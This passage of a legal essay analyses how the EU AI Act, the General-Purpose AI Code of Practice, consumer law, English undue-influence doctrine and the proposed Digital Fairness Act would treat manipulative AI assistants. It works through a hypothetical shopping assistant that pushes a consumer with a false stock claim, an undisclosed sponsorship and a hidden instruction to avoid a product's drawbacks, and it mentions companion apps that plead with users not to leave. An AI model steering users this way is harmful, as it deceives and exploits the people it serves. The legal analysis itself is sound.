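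Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's ban on manipulative AI requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring that a company using purposefully manipulative techniques intended significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The Act's wording, "with the objective, or the effect", favours the second reading, although the word "purposefully" leaves some room for the first. If the effect is enough, a randomised experiment could be central to a case, whereas proof of intent would more likely come from internal emails. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which will have to settle the question.

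The ban also leaves out much of the influence that worries researchers. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems described in the guidelines as unlikely to cause significant harm. These systems include AI companions designed to make users more engaged, provided the companions do not manipulate or deceive them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

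The code requires the developer to examine what a model could do, without requiring proof that it has already misled someone like Marta. This makes the code the closest of these templates to a test of steering power. It also covers persuasion without sanctions. But it does not bind the retailer, and a pushy shopping assistant is unlikely to count as a large enough risk for the code to apply.

Marta has a much better case under EU consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a regulator would broadly have to show that the retailer misled or pressured consumers in a way likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. It would not have to prove intent or significant harm. The false stock claim and the hidden sponsorship could both qualify. In Britain, the CMA also considers it probably unlawful for an AI agent to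 steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests.

This directive and the AI Act both refer to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. This is Dahl's counterfactual, which the labour courts did not need. However, consumer law requires only a *likely* effect, so a regulator can win a case without running an experiment.

The directive covers businesses dealing with consumers, so it would not cover a chatbot that persuaded someone to leave a spouse when no purchase or service was involved. The "average consumer" is also an awkward standard for an assistant that tailors its arguments to each person. An argument that works on Marta because the assistant knows she is anxious about money might not persuade the average consumer.

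In England and similar legal systems, the contract law doctrine of undue influence lets people undo a gift or contract they made under someone's improper influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had given her property to a religious sisterhood whose rules required obedience and barred her from seeking outside advice without permission. The Court of Appeal considered this undue influence even though nobody had threatened her, but she lost because she had waited about six years after leaving before she sued.

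People can prove undue influence directly, or they can rely on a presumption that resembles the one in the Platform Work Directive. Under *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a person normally needs to show only that they placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party can rebut the presumption by showing that the person acted freely, for example with evidence that they received independent advice.

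Marta's claim of undue influence would fail because buying a €900 washing machine from a shop that sells them needs no explanation. She might still be able to cancel under a different rule, because the stock claim was false. The result could change if she had confided in a companion app for a year and then given its owner €20,000. Undue influence is the best legal match for steering that works through trust, because it requires neither a lie nor a sanction. But it applies to one transaction at a time, and only afterwards. If another company's assistant had influenced her, she would generally also have to show that the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

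| Law | Who answers for it | Marta's purchase | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Employer | Not covered | The retailer pays Marta for work that the assistant directs |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Developer or retailer | Probably allowed, because the harm is small | The assistant sells ruinous loans |
| Code of practice | Developer that has signed | Not covered by itself | The model can manipulate people on a large scale |
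| Consumer law | Retailer | Probably unlawful | The assistant discloses the sponsor and makes no false claims |
| Undue influence | Seller or recipient of a gift | Stands | A trusted companion obtains a large gift for its owner |

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. It would keep the substance of the old rules and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and other digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

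Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever the company's business model. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an existing EU law on online platforms. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, objects that Article 25 covers only the interface and not manipulation in the system underneath. Article 10 could have the same gap, since Marta sees the assistant's questions on her screen but not the instruction to avoid the subject of noise.

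The proposal could also cover companion apps that plead with users not to leave. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so a company could break the rules by manipulating people into staying as well as into paying. It also recognises that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable.

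Article 26 covers software agents that can make contracts for consumers. Users would choose whether the agent must ask before every purchase, before some, or never. But if the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of the user's choice. If the assistant could buy the machine for Marta, it would have to tell her about the sponsor first.

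Disclosure may not help her much. In the book-shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no statistically clear difference to what people chose. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* for leaving too much responsibility with users. The confirmation rule could still affect companies. As Legal 500 points out, an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask before every purchase in which it had a conflict of interest. A company that wanted to sell an agent that never interrupts would therefore have a reason to give up commissions.
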